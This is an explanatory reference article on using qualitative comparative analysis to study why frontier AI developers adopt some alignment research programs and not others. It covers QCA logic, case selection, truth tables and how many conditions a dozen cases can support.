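# Qualitative comparative analysis for comparing a dozen AI alignment research programs

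## What the method does when success has several routes

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for comparing a modest number of cases, such as countries, companies or strikes, to find which combinations of features go with an outcome. Here the cases are research programs in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended. The outcome is adoption, meaning that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) uses the research. The social scientist Charles Ragin introduced QCA in 1987, and researchers have since applied it in political science, management, public health and many other fields.

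Suppose a developer adopts two programs. The first offers a technique that is cheap to run and has a measured benefit. The second is expensive and its benefit is unknown, but a regulator requires it. Low cost and a measured benefit together explain the first adoption, and regulation explains the second, so asking which single factor matters most is misleading. "Low cost matters most" would be poor advice for a new team that couldn't also show a benefit.

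A researcher using QCA looks for combinations of conditions that are enough for the outcome. A condition is any feature of a case that may help to produce the outcome. The examples here use invented programs and four conditions: the team is embedded with a developer (E), the technique has a low cost to the developer (L), the technique has a measured benefit (M), and someone outside the developer requires it (R).

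### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if every case with the condition also has the outcome, so the cases with the condition are a subset of the cases with the outcome. A condition is necessary if every case with the outcome also has the condition, so the cases with the outcome are the subset. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) gives the example of HIV infection, which is necessary for AIDS. Everyone with AIDS has HIV, but with modern treatment fewer and fewer people with HIV develop AIDS.

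If developers adopt every program that a regulator requires, then a regulator's requirement (R) is sufficient for adoption. Only a required program that no developer adopts can refute this. Programs that developers adopt without a requirement are not evidence against it. Misangyi, Greckhamer and colleagues (2017) make the same point about companies in *Embracing Causal Complexity*. Even if all firms that fit their industry well perform well, other firms may do so because they hold lucrative patents or a near-monopoly.

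Real cases seldom fit a pattern perfectly, so researchers often accept patterns that almost always hold. For necessity, Rubinson and Ragin require that more than 90% of the cases with the outcome have the condition. With only a dozen programs, this leaves almost no room for exceptions. If developers adopted six of the twelve and one of those six lacked a measured benefit (M), only five in six, or 83%, would have it, and M would fail the test.

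### Combinations and alternative routes

Few conditions are necessary or sufficient on their own. More often a cause works only in combination with others, which the QCA literature calls conjunctural causation. For example, a technique that is both cheap and proven gets adopted, while one that is only cheap or only proven does not. The same result can also come about by several separate routes (equifinality), as when a regulator's demand leads to adoption regardless of cost or proof.

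QCA has a compact notation for such patterns. An asterisk means "and", a plus sign means "or", and a tilde means "not". The rule just described is

L\*M + R → adoption

Each side of the plus sign is a path, a combination of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. The "or" is inclusive, so a cheap, proven and required program belongs to both paths. The arrow stands for logical implication, so wherever the left side holds, the right side does too. Wagemann and Schneider (2010), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) and Fuzzy-Sets*, advise against reading it as "leads to", because researchers write a necessary condition with the arrow pointing from the outcome to the condition, and an outcome does not lead to its own precondition. Many publications mark absence with a lowercase letter instead of the tilde.

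A condition can help on one route and hurt on another. In E\*M + ~E\*R → adoption, an embedded team (E) wins over its colleagues by measuring a benefit (M), while a regulator requires (R) only methods from teams independent of the developer (~E). Whether a team should embed itself then depends on which route it takes.

Olav Stokke studied ten attempts to shame parties to international fisheries agreements into better behavior, using five conditions, which is about the size of a comparison of a dozen research programs. In *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research*, Ragin derived two paths to success from Stokke's study. In both, the shamers had the backing of the agreement's scientific advisory body. In the first, the target also needed future deals and faced political damage at home. In the second, the change the shamers wanted was not inconvenient to the target. The ten cases filled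 only eight of the 32 possible combinations of conditions, so the two-path result rests partly on assumptions about combinations that never occurred.

### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

In the formula L\*M + R, low cost (L) is neither sufficient nor necessary for adoption, but it is a necessary part of L\*M, a combination that is sufficient. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) illustrates this kind of cause with a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The experts know that a short circuit starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place, and that an overturned oil stove could have burned the house just as well. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire.

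Mackie called this an INUS condition, after the initials of *insufficient*, *necessary*, *unnecessary* and *sufficient*. For low cost the four parts are these:

1. L is insufficient. A cheap technique without a measured benefit does not get adopted.
2. L is a necessary part of L\*M. Without it only M remains, and M is not enough either.
3. The combination L\*M is unnecessary, because a program can also succeed through R.
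4. The combination L\*M is sufficient. Developers adopt every program that has both.

"Necessary" in the second step means only that the part is not redundant, though another condition might replace it. For example, a grant that pays the developer's costs could combine with a measured benefit just as well as low cost does.

Mackie's general form is (A\*X + Y), where A is the INUS condition, X is whatever must accompany it, and Y is all the other routes to the outcome. The whole expression must be necessary as well as sufficient, so it has to cover every case with the outcome. Users of QCA usually don't meet this requirement. If a formula leaves two adopted programs unexplained, its conditions are parts of sufficient combinations, but Mackie would not have called them INUS conditions.

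The analysis also applies to single cases. Roughly, low cost caused the adoption of a particular program if the program was cheap and had a measured benefit, and no other sufficient combination of conditions was present. If a regulator also required the program, the claim about cost is doubtful, because the program would have been in use anyway.

An INUS condition may also be necessary if it appears in every path. Low cost appears in both paths of L\*M + L\*R → adoption, which factors into L\*(M + R), so the formula implies that no program succeeds without it. Wagemann and Schneider warn that inferring necessity this way is valid only if the data include every possible combination and no two cases with the same conditions differ in outcome. Even a necessary condition may do little to explain why some attempts worked. In Stokke's data, scientific backing is present in all four of the combinations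 that succeeded, but also in three of the four that failed.

Even when the formula fits perfectly, a regular association may not be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) includes an example that Mackie took up as a problem for his own theory. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London go home. With the right background conditions added, the hooters qualify as an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving, although both happen because it is five o'clock. Similarly, a developer that has already decided to use an alignment technique may pay for a careful measurement of its benefit. Measurement could then precede adoption every time without helping to cause it.

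### Why failure needs its own analysis

The rule for failure is the negation of the whole rule for success. If L\*M + R were the complete rule for adoption, its negation would be ~R\*(~L + ~M), so a program would fail if nobody required it and it was either costly or unmeasured. Reversing each condition separately would wrongly suggest that a program fails only when it is costly, unmeasured and not required. That would miss programs that are not required and lack just one of L and M.

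Without the complete rule for success, a researcher cannot derive the causes of failure by logic. Even if every required program succeeds, programs that nobody requires may succeed or fail. Failure may also have its own causes. A program can fail because its team breaks up, but keeping the team together is not enough to make it succeed. In *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, Ragin found that having both low-income parents and an unfavorable domestic situation was associated with being poor, while having both education and test scores that were not low was associated with avoiding poverty. Regressions on the same data masked this difference. Rubinson and Ragin therefore recommend a separate analysis of the cases without the outcome.

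Writers on QCA call this "asymmetry". Some management scholars also use the word for a condition that matters in one combination and is irrelevant or harmful in another, as with the embedded team above.

### The contrast with regression

Regression, the standard statistical tool for such questions, starts from an equation of the form

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + … + e

where y is the outcome, each x is a factor, a is a constant and e is the error. Each coefficient b is a net effect: the difference one factor makes with the others held constant. In this basic form the effect of a factor is the same whatever the other factors are.

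A small calculation for this reference shows what a least-squares fit gives when adoption has two routes. It uses eight invented programs, one for each combination of low cost (L), measured benefit (M) and an outside requirement (R). A program is adopted exactly when it has both L and M, or has R (L\*M + R). Fitting a linear equation with a separate term for each condition gives a constant of 0 and coefficients of 0.25 for L, 0.25 for M and 0.75 for R.

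| L | M | R | Adopted | Predicted by regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

The coefficient of 0.25 for low cost is an average over four situations. When a program has a measured benefit and nobody requires it, low cost decides the outcome. In the other three situations low cost changes nothing, so the effect isn't 0.25 for any individual program. The average also depends on which programs are in the data. Among the four that nobody requires, the coefficient doubles to 0.5.

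A factor's net effect also depends on which other factors are in the analysis. Ragin's *The Limitations of Net-Effects Thinking* recalls the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, which reported that test scores had a strong net effect on poverty. Critics used the same data and technique but included many more variables alongside test scores, and found a weak effect.

Regression can represent the rule if the equation includes interaction terms, which multiply factors together. In ordinary arithmetic, adoption = R + L×M − L×M×R fits all eight programs exactly. But with four conditions, an equation with every interaction needs sixteen coefficients, and twelve programs are too few to estimate them. QCA faces the same shortage of cases, which leaves some combinations that no program has tried. This is called limited diversity. Rubinson and Ragin say that QCA is the wrong technique for finding each factor's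 separate contribution.

### From crisp sets to fuzzy sets

Ragin developed QCA after having trouble with interaction terms. *Introduction to the 2014 Edition* (2014) of *The Comparative Method* describes a 1975 study by Ragin and Daniel Chirot, which traced the intensity of the 1907 Romanian peasant revolt to peasant traditionalism and market forces acting together. After years of further work on such models, Ragin concluded that interactions of three or more factors were too fragile to rely on. Ragin turned to Boolean algebra, the logic of switching circuits, to analyze combinations directly, and presented the resulting method in *The Comparative Method* in 1987.

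That version used crisp sets, in which a case is either a member (1) or not (0). *Fuzzy-Set Social Science* (2000) added fuzzy sets, which also allow degrees of membership between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the crossover point, a case is neither more in the set nor more out of it. A crisp set is a fuzzy set with only two values, and one analysis can mix both kinds. *Redesigning Social Inquiry* (2008) added systematic procedures for calibration, which means deciding what evidence a case needs for each score.

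With fuzzy sets, the signs mean the same but are calculated from membership scores. "Not" is 1 minus the score, "and" is the lowest score, and "or" is the highest. A program with 0.8 membership in L, 0.6 in M and 0.1 in R has 0.6 in L\*M and 0.6 in L\*M + R. A combination is fully sufficient if no program's membership in it exceeds that program's membership in the outcome.

### Where twelve cases fall, and the steps of an analysis

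Rubinson and Ragin recommend QCA for 10 to 50 cases, which is too many to keep in one's head but too few for most statistical techniques. They class 11 to 50 as an intermediate number, so twelve is near the bottom of that range. Wagemann and Schneider think a full QCA makes no sense with two, four or eight cases, while Ragin's lecture slides start the usual range at five. A researcher can still know each of twelve programs well, and with so few cases, much of the argument has to depend on that knowledge.

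The researcher begins by choosing the outcome, a set of cases that could plausibly have had it, and a few conditions. After calibrating the data, the researcher tests each condition for necessity and then builds a truth table, which has one row for each possible combination of conditions. Where programs in the same row differ in outcome, the researcher re-examines the cases to find out why. Software then simplifies the table. If two combinations are both associated with adoption and differ in only one condition, the software removes that condition, so L\*M\*E and L\*M\*~E become L\*M. The researcher checks the resulting paths against the programs' histories and repeats the analysis for the programs that failed. In practice the order is loose, and researchers often revise their choice of conditions or cases after finding an awkward row in the truth table.

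## Choosing the programs and defining success

In QCA, as Rubinson and Ragin point out, the researcher uses knowledge of the field to choose both the outcome and the cases. With a dozen cases, each choice matters. Thomann and Maggetti (2020), in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, warn that the method is very sensitive to individual cases, because the truth table treats every combination of conditions as equally important, however many cases show it.

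### Agendas, organizations and projects

Organizations are the easiest cases to list. They have names, founding dates, staff and funders, so a researcher can easily see a team's size and whether it is independent of the developers. But organizations change their agendas. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) recounts how OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023. The plan was to use 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then to learn to control AI systems much smarter than people. It ended within a year, too soon to judge whether developers would have taken up its results.

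Large organizations also pursue many agendas at once. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, with subjects as different as interpretability (how models work inside) and the character of its models, so one adoption score can't describe them all. If the organization is itself a frontier developer, adoption may only mean that it uses its own work.

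A single project, such as a paper or a piece of software, has a date, authors and often public code, so it is easier to find out whether a developer used it. Projects are also the most numerous, so using them would supply the most cases. But a technique usually develops over a series of papers, and developers seldom adopt one paper on its own. Ten papers by one team share most of their conditions, so they are closer to one case than to ten.

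Agendas fit the question best, because cost, evidence of benefit and adoption build up over many projects, often at several organizations. But their boundaries are vague. Arb Research describes an agenda as spanning papers and organizations "in a messy many-to-many relation". An agenda's members may share methods, aims or only a circle of collaborators. The review's entries range in size from an estimated one to ten full-time staff, for tests of whether models can hide messages in their output, to more than 500, for "iterative alignment", the everyday adjustment of models by developers' training teams. In an agenda as large as the latter, some teams work inside a developer and others outside, so the question of whether the team is embedded (E) has no single answer. A researcher can avoid this by narrowing each agenda until it has one main technique and one leading team.

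### How the categories change the number of cases

The 2025 review is the third annual edition and covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Its text puts the number of agendas at about 70. A count made for this reference, excluding the review's company profiles, gives 7 themes, 74 agendas and 772 outputs (mostly papers and blog posts), some listed more than once.

| Theme | Subject | Agendas | Listed outputs |
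| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box safety | Understanding and controlling how current models behave | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | Interpretability | 14 | 202 |
| Safety by construction | Designs that come with assurances | 3 | 13 |
| Make AI solve it | AI that supervises, explains or aligns other AI | 5 | 25 |
| Theory | Mathematical and philosophical foundations | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | Groups of AIs and people | 6 | 62 |
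| Evals | Tests of what models can do and tend to do | 12 | 183 |
| Total | | 74 | 772 |

Seven themes are too few for a normal QCA, and 74 agendas are more than one researcher can know well. To get a dozen cases, the researcher has to merge categories or select among them. If interpretability is one of twelve cases and the researcher splits it into its fourteen agendas, the table grows to 25 cases, more than half of them interpretability. If all fourteen share the same conditions and outcome, they still fill only one row of the truth table, and the paths usually stay the same. But they dominate measures that count cases, such as consistency, which is the share of cases with a given combination of conditions that also show the outcome. If the fourteen differ in outcome, treating them as one case hid that difference.

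Other lists divide the field differently. *Orthodox Problems*, a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, also sorts the review's agendas by the problem they could help to solve, with 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and only six under the tendency of AI agents to resist correction. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, puts training on human feedback and training on a written constitution into one category, while Arb Research treats them separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses much broader areas, such as risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems.

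The categories also change between editions. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research replaced its main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between black-box and white-box methods, and split and merged many agendas during the work. It also tried automatic clustering, with poor results. Since no list is the natural one, a researcher should settle on the categories before looking at which programs succeeded. Otherwise, they could make almost any path look well supported by splitting the successful programs and merging the failed ones.

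A survey is also only a first list of candidates. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio pointed out that all three outputs listed in the entry on the company's work had nonexistent titles, although the links led to real work.

### From the final goal to outcomes that vary

The final goal of alignment research, safe advanced AI, cannot be the outcome in a QCA. Nobody has yet observed how AI far more capable than people turns out, so every program would have the same score and there would be no difference to explain. Waiting would not solve the problem, because the result would be the same for all twelve programs, including any that had contributed nothing to it.

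A researcher therefore has to use an earlier result that some programs reach and others don't. There are at least five candidates, from the easiest to observe to the closest to the final goal:

1. *Published.* Anyone can check this, but it shows only that a team finished something. A survey that draws its cases from publications contains almost no program that fails, so the outcome hardly varies.
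2. *Taken up by other researchers.* Citations and follow-up papers are public too, but they don't show whether a developer finds the work useful. In the 2025 review, sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate interpretable features, has 44 outputs, more than any other agenda except attacks on current models. In the same period, a Google DeepMind team published negative results for the technique and announced that it was giving it lower priority.
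3. *Used in a developer's tests.* The evidence is mostly in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. A developer can run a test, see a bad result and release the model anyway, so this step does not show that the research changed anything.
4. *Used in a released model.* Here the research has affected a product, but perhaps without making it safer. The developer may have included the technique because it was cheap or because a regulator asked for it.
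5. *Shown to reduce a harm.* This needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and few programs have one.

The analyst also has to choose what counts as a harm at the last step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, note that progress toward aligned AI is hard to measure, whereas public benchmarks already measure many failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their automated researchers developed training methods that significantly reduced all ten types of failure they studied. This is good evidence of fewer failures on tests, but it doesn't measure harm to users. The overall risk can also grow while such measures improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement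 has not kept up with the higher stakes.

The examples here usually use adoption as the outcome, which covers the third and fourth steps. These steps are the most likely to divide a dozen programs into two groups of useful size, and they directly concern what developers do. A program can skip steps; for example, a developer can build a technique into a model without publishing anything, and a test for dangerous capabilities may inform every release without becoming part of a model. If the outcome were use in a released model, a successful testing program would count as a failure.

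### Which programs to include

The sample must contain failures. If a researcher collects only adopted programs, every observed combination has a consistency of 1 and looks sufficient for adoption.

Successes alone can still show which conditions the adopted programs have in common. Ragin defends this use with an example from a well-known textbook that uses made-up data on business graduates. The textbook warns that looking only at high earners makes the link between accounting courses and income seem weaker. Ragin replies that 82% of the high earners had taken three or four such courses, which a qualitative researcher would notice at once. But without data on the low earners, nobody can tell whether the courses were just as common among them. The most useful failures are therefore programs that resemble the successes, such as a cheap technique with a measured benefit that no developer adopted.

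A failure is informative only if success was possible. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, therefore advise researchers to select only negative cases in which the outcome could have occurred. Ragin illustrates the difficulty of defining these cases with mass protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund demanded of debtor countries. The negative cases could be all less developed countries without protests, only those with high debts, or only those on which the Fund imposed severe conditions. A narrower definition leaves fewer cases, but a larger share of them could plausibly have had protests.

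Including irrelevant failures can create a misleading correlation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that four programs have a measured benefit and four do not, and that developers adopt two from each group. The correlation between measured benefit and adoption is zero. Now add four philosophical projects that never produced a technique, and so have no measured benefit and no adoption. The correlation rises to 0.25, although nothing about the original eight programs has changed. The consistency of measured benefit (M) as a sufficient condition for adoption stays at two out of four, because it counts only programs with a measured benefit.

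So irrelevant failures can distort QCA's test of sufficiency only if they have the condition being tested. Suppose a low-cost method had a measured benefit on toy models, but no developer's system at the time could have run it. Its failure would count against the path L\*M, even though it could not have succeeded.

Deciding what was possible requires a cutoff. *Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a study that applied the principle, objects that any cutoff is subjective. Its author tried the median and then the average of each explanatory variable, and both excluded almost no cases. The appendix also quotes Mahoney and Goertz's usual practice of setting the cutoff high enough that at least one explanatory condition is clearly present in every case. In the adoption example, this would remove every program with none of the four conditions (E, L, M and R). That row of the truth table would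 then be empty by design, even though a developer might adopt such a program for some other reason.

It is safer to judge whether adoption was possible by facts outside the four conditions, such as whether the program produced something a developer could have run and whether developers had suitable models at the time. This standard excludes most work on the philosophical foundations of agency from a study of adoption, but that work would belong in a study of uptake by other researchers.

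Programs also need time to be adopted. Suppose a developer adopts one program five years after its first result, while another program is only two years old and has not been adopted. Counting adoptions to date makes the older program a success and the younger one a failure, even though neither had been adopted at two years. A researcher can instead give every program the same period, such as three years from its first public result. In December 2026, this excludes programs whose first result came after December 2023, including some of the most active agendas. The researcher also needs to date the conditions, because a benefit measured only after a developer adopted the technique can't help explain the adoption.

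### Abandoned programs leave few records

The 2025 review has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive, with only two entries. More have probably failed. The review relies on public information, and Arb Research says it mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, so it would miss a team that gave up before publishing. Arb Research also warns that the absence of a paper or researcher from the review is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

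Some people write up their failures. *Retrospective*, by the founder of the alignment startup AISafety.com, attributes the company's end to rapid advances in language models and the ordinary difficulties of startups. But people who write such accounts may differ from those who don't, so a few accounts do not make up for the missing ones.

The gap can change a result. Suppose public records show four programs that were cheap and had a measured benefit, and developers adopted all four. The consistency of L\*M is then 4/4, or 1. If developers rejected two other programs that were also cheap and had a measured benefit, but no public record of them exists, the true consistency is 4/6, or 0.67, which is too low to call L\*M a reliable route to adoption. A researcher could not detect this error from the table of known cases.

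One remedy is to start with an old list, such as the agendas in the 2023 edition of the review or the grants a funder announced that year, and find out what became of each entry. This catches programs that ended after the list was made, but misses those that ended before anyone listed them. Tracing the agendas is laborious because the categories change, and an agenda that disappeared from the list may have merged with another.

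Researchers should also record how each program failed. Ragin recommends asking "What happened instead?" about negative cases. OpenAI ended Superalignment early, advances in language models overtook AISafety.com, and Google DeepMind gave sparse coding lower priority after negative results. Scoring all three as 0 for non-adoption would group together endings that are unlikely to have the same causes.

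### Programs share people, money and ideas

Alignment research programs share people, funders and papers. Jan Leike co-led Superalignment at OpenAI and by 2025 headed a team at Anthropic. The review lists Mary Phuong and David Lindner, both of Google DeepMind, under tests of situational awareness (whether a model knows it is being tested) and tests of scheming (whether it secretly pursues its own aims). It names Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, among the funders of eight of the twelve evaluation agendas. One paper on training models not to scheme appears under OpenAI's work, tests of scheming, and attacks on current models.

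This matters less if the aim is only to describe the twelve programs. As Rubinson and Ragin explain, QCA describes patterns in a set of cases however the researcher selected them. It matters more if a new team wants to learn from the result. If one safety team at a developer adopts four related techniques in a single decision, the table shows four successes for one event. A common funder could also pay for measurements of benefit and help the same programs reach developers. Measurement and adoption would then appear together across cases without one causing the other.

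A researcher can merge programs that share both a team and an adoption decision, and choose the rest from different organizations where possible. Some programs will still be linked, so a table of shared staff, funders and developers lets readers see how many of the twelve cases are independent.

### Programs from different years

Research agendas from 2018 and 2026 were pursued under different conditions, even if they share a name. One current agenda is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but there was little to monitor in 2018 because language models did not yet work this way. External requirements have also changed. Arb Research lists obligations under SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, for all five American developers it profiles. No 2018 program could have benefited from that law, so a researcher who compares programs across the two dates may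 mistake the effect of the period for the effect of a requirement (R).

Much shorter gaps can matter too. The founder of AISafety.com theorized that some weaknesses of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, reflected a general inability of language models to reason strategically. *Retrospective* records that the theory proved false within 18 months. A program that relied on such a theory could have looked promising when it began but pointless before its first results were ready.

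The simplest protection is to compare programs that began within a few years of each other. Thomann and Maggetti note that the criteria for selecting cases also limit where the findings hold, so twelve agendas from 2021 to 2023 support conclusions only about agendas from that period. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the wider range and add the period as a condition, but each added condition doubles the number of rows in the truth table.

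## How many conditions twelve cases can carry

Each condition doubles the number of rows in the truth table, so k conditions make 2^k rows. Three conditions make 8 rows, four make 16, five make 32 and six make 64. Each program can fill only one row, so twelve programs leave at least 4 rows empty with four conditions, 20 with five and 52 with six. Because of this limited diversity, the result depends partly on what the researcher assumes about the empty rows, or remainders.

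### Why real cases leave more rows empty

These counts of empty rows are minimums, because some programs will share a row. If twelve programs fell into 16 rows at random, they would leave 7.4 rows empty on average. The ten attempts at shaming that Olav Stokke studied filled eight of 32 rows. Random placement would fill 8.7 on average, so the small number of cases is enough to explain the gaps there.

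Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, gives three reasons for an empty row: the sample may be too small, one condition may help to bring about another, or the combination may be logically impossible. In a German survey that Glaesser reanalyzes, 149 people who had started at the most basic type of secondary school filled all 16 combinations of four conditions. But four rows held three people or fewer, while two held 17 each. Two of the conditions, parents' education and social class, tend to go together.

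The conditions in the adoption example are probably related too. An embedded team (E) can test its technique on the developer's own models, which makes a measured benefit (M) more likely. A regulator will seldom require (R) a technique that nobody has shown to work, so R without M should be rare. If a researcher added a fifth condition, that an independent team has confirmed the benefit, that condition could not occur without M, so eight of the 32 rows would be impossible.

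More cases can fill truth table rows that are empty because the sample is small. They are less likely to fill rows for combinations of conditions that rarely occur together, and they cannot fill rows for impossible combinations.

### Contradictory rows and how to resolve them

Suppose a researcher compares invented programs on E, L and R, but not on measured benefit. Two of the programs are cheap, independent of the developer and not required by anyone. A developer adopted one and rejected the other. This row is contradictory, and E, L and R, as the researcher coded them, can't explain why the outcomes differ.

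Such a row is useful because it reveals a problem before the software produces a formula. Regression would put the discrepancy into the error term. In Schneider and Rohlfing's outline of a QCA, the researcher examines contradictory rows before simplifying the table and responds by adding or removing conditions or cases.

The coding is the easiest thing to check. The developer may have adopted the "rejected" technique under another name, or the "cheap" program may need a second copy of the model. If the coding is right, the researcher can look for a missing condition. Here the adopted program had a measured benefit and the other did not, so adding M puts them in separate rows.

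The researcher might also find that the rejected program never produced anything a developer could run. Then it doesn't belong in the study, but the researcher has to apply the same standard to the other eleven, including the successes. Dropping a case only because it contradicts the others would make any pattern look perfect.

If none of this works, the researcher can keep the contradictory row and judge it by its consistency. Rubinson, Gerrits and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Common Errors in QCA*, report that most reviewers expect a consistency of at least 0.8. A row with one exception reaches this only if it has five or more cases. In a study of twelve programs, most rows have one to three cases, so a single exception usually rules out the row.

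### How extra conditions hide contradictions

Adding a condition can split a row but never merge two, so it can remove contradictions but not create them, even if the condition has nothing to do with the outcome. If the adopted program's lead researcher had a doctorate and the other program's did not, a condition for doctorates would resolve the contradiction just as well as M. Four well-chosen conditions can give each of the twelve programs its own row, which makes contradictions impossible whatever the outcomes are.

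A calculation made for this reference shows how fast the protection weakens. Suppose a coin flip decides whether developers adopt each program, so no condition matters. In each filled row, the first program can have either outcome, and each of the others has a one-half chance of matching it. With N programs in r filled rows, N − r programs must match to avoid a contradiction, and the chance that they all do is 2^(r − N). If twelve programs fill eight rows, four must match, and the chance is 1 in 16.

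The number of filled rows depends on where the programs fall. The table gives averages for twelve programs that fall into the rows at random.

| Conditions | Rows | Empty rows | Programs alone in their row | Chance of no contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 21.9 | 8.5 | 36% |
| 6 | 64 | 53.0 | 10.1 | 60% |

With six conditions, pure noise usually produces a table without contradictions. Software will turn that table into paths with a consistency of 1.

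The same figures show how much support a table without contradictions provides. If adoption follows an exact rule and the researcher has included every condition in it, the table never has a contradiction. With three conditions, a table without contradictions is therefore about 40 times as likely under such a rule as under coin flips. With four conditions it is about 8 times as likely, with five less than 3 times, and with six less than twice.

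Real tables can differ from this model in two ways. First, programs can cluster in a few rows, which makes contradictions easier to detect but leaves more remainders. If twelve programs fill only six of 16 rows, the chance of no contradiction under coin flips is 1 in 64, and there are ten remainders instead of about seven. Second, outcomes can be lopsided, which makes contradictions harder to detect. If developers adopt three quarters of all programs, two programs in the same row agree by chance 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher can allow for both by shuffling the outcomes in the actual table.

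### Marx and Dusa's benchmarks

*Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (csQCA), Contradictions and Consistency Benchmarks for Model Specification* (Marx and Dusa, 2011) used simulation to test whether QCA produces contradictions when the conditions are wrong. As Befani (2016) describes it, Marx and Dusa generated millions of random truth tables with fixed numbers of cases and conditions, and recorded the share with at least one contradictory row. A random table without any contradiction counted as a failure, because a researcher could not see from it that the data were noise.

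With twelve cases, 98% of the random tables had a contradiction with three conditions, 87% with four, 65% with five and 41% with six. These shares are close to those from the coin-flip calculation. Marx and Dusa suggested that researchers use only combinations of cases and conditions for which at least 90% of random tables have a contradiction. That requires at least 10 cases for three conditions, 13 for four, 18 for five and 25 for six, so a study of twelve programs can use at most three conditions. The adoption example has four, which would require one more program.

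Simpler rules give similar limits. Rihoux (2016) recommends at least three cases per condition, which allows up to four conditions for twelve programs. Preferably, there should also be at least as many cases as truth table rows, which lowers the limit to three conditions.

Individual paths can be unreliable even when the analysis passes the benchmark. Befani calculates that if outcomes were coin flips, three cases would all have the same outcome 25% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only with six or more independent cases. If half of twelve programs are cheap and half of those have a measured benefit, L\*M covers three programs, so even a perfect record for that path would be weak evidence by itself.

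In a later simulation, however, extra conditions seemed to protect against false results, probably because they made QCA return nothing more often. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, ran 2.5 million analyses of random data with 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions. Each additional condition lowered the odds of a false result by about 13%, and each additional case raised them by about 3%. Gibson and Vann counted any formula QCA returned as a false result, even one from a table full of contradictions. They also varied the number of cases a row needed before the analysis would use it, from one to six. With more conditions, the cases are spread across more rows, so fewer rows reach the required number and the analysis more often returns nothing.

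Raising this minimum was the most effective safeguard in the simulation. Each extra case required per row cut the odds of a false result by about half. The safeguard is hard to apply to twelve programs, because with four conditions and programs placed in rows at random, a minimum of two per row would discard about six of them.

### The objection that benchmarks cause errors

Mkrtchyan and Thiem, in *A Phantom Menace*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a random process could reproduce any data set that a real causal structure generates, so researchers shouldn't worry that QCA can't distinguish random data from real data. They also argue that Marx and Dusa's benchmarks force researchers into causal errors instead of preventing them.

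The first argument is true but inconclusive. Coin flips could produce a table that follows L\*M + R exactly, but how often they produce a table that looks as orderly as the real one matters more. With three conditions, that happens about once in 40 tries.

The second argument is more serious for a small study, as an invented example shows. Suppose that L\*M + R is the true rule, and that a researcher drops M to stay within three conditions. Among the low-cost programs that nobody requires, the ones with a measured benefit happen to be exactly the ones with embedded teams. Without M, the truth table has no contradictions and yields L\*E + R. A new team would wrongly conclude that it should join a developer, rather than measure its program's benefit. If the researcher had kept M, the data still could not have separated E from M, but both explanations would have been visible.

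Using too many conditions can make noise look like a pattern, while using too few can lead a researcher to mistake one cause for another. Marx and Dusa's table covers only the first risk, so it is more useful for judging how much to infer from a truth table without contradictions than for choosing which causes to consider. With twelve programs and good prior reasons for four conditions, keeping all four is defensible, but the absence of contradictions is then only moderate evidence of a real pattern. With five or six conditions, it is hardly evidence at all, and the argument has to rest on the programs' histories.

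### Adding cases instead

Glaesser (2024), in *Case-to-Condition Ratios in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, prefers adding cases to dropping conditions. She doubts that any simple benchmark can help, because the right number depends partly on the goals and circumstances of the research. For example, adding one program would meet the benchmark for four conditions, but would raise the share of random tables with a contradiction only from 87% to 92%.

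A researcher can add cases only if the study doesn't already include all of them. Glaesser's earlier article on limited diversity uses the breakdown of democracy in Europe between the world wars as an example of a complete population. There are no more countries to add, although one could argue that similar processes occur in other periods. In other studies, more cases exist or could exist, and the researcher usually wants the findings to apply to them.

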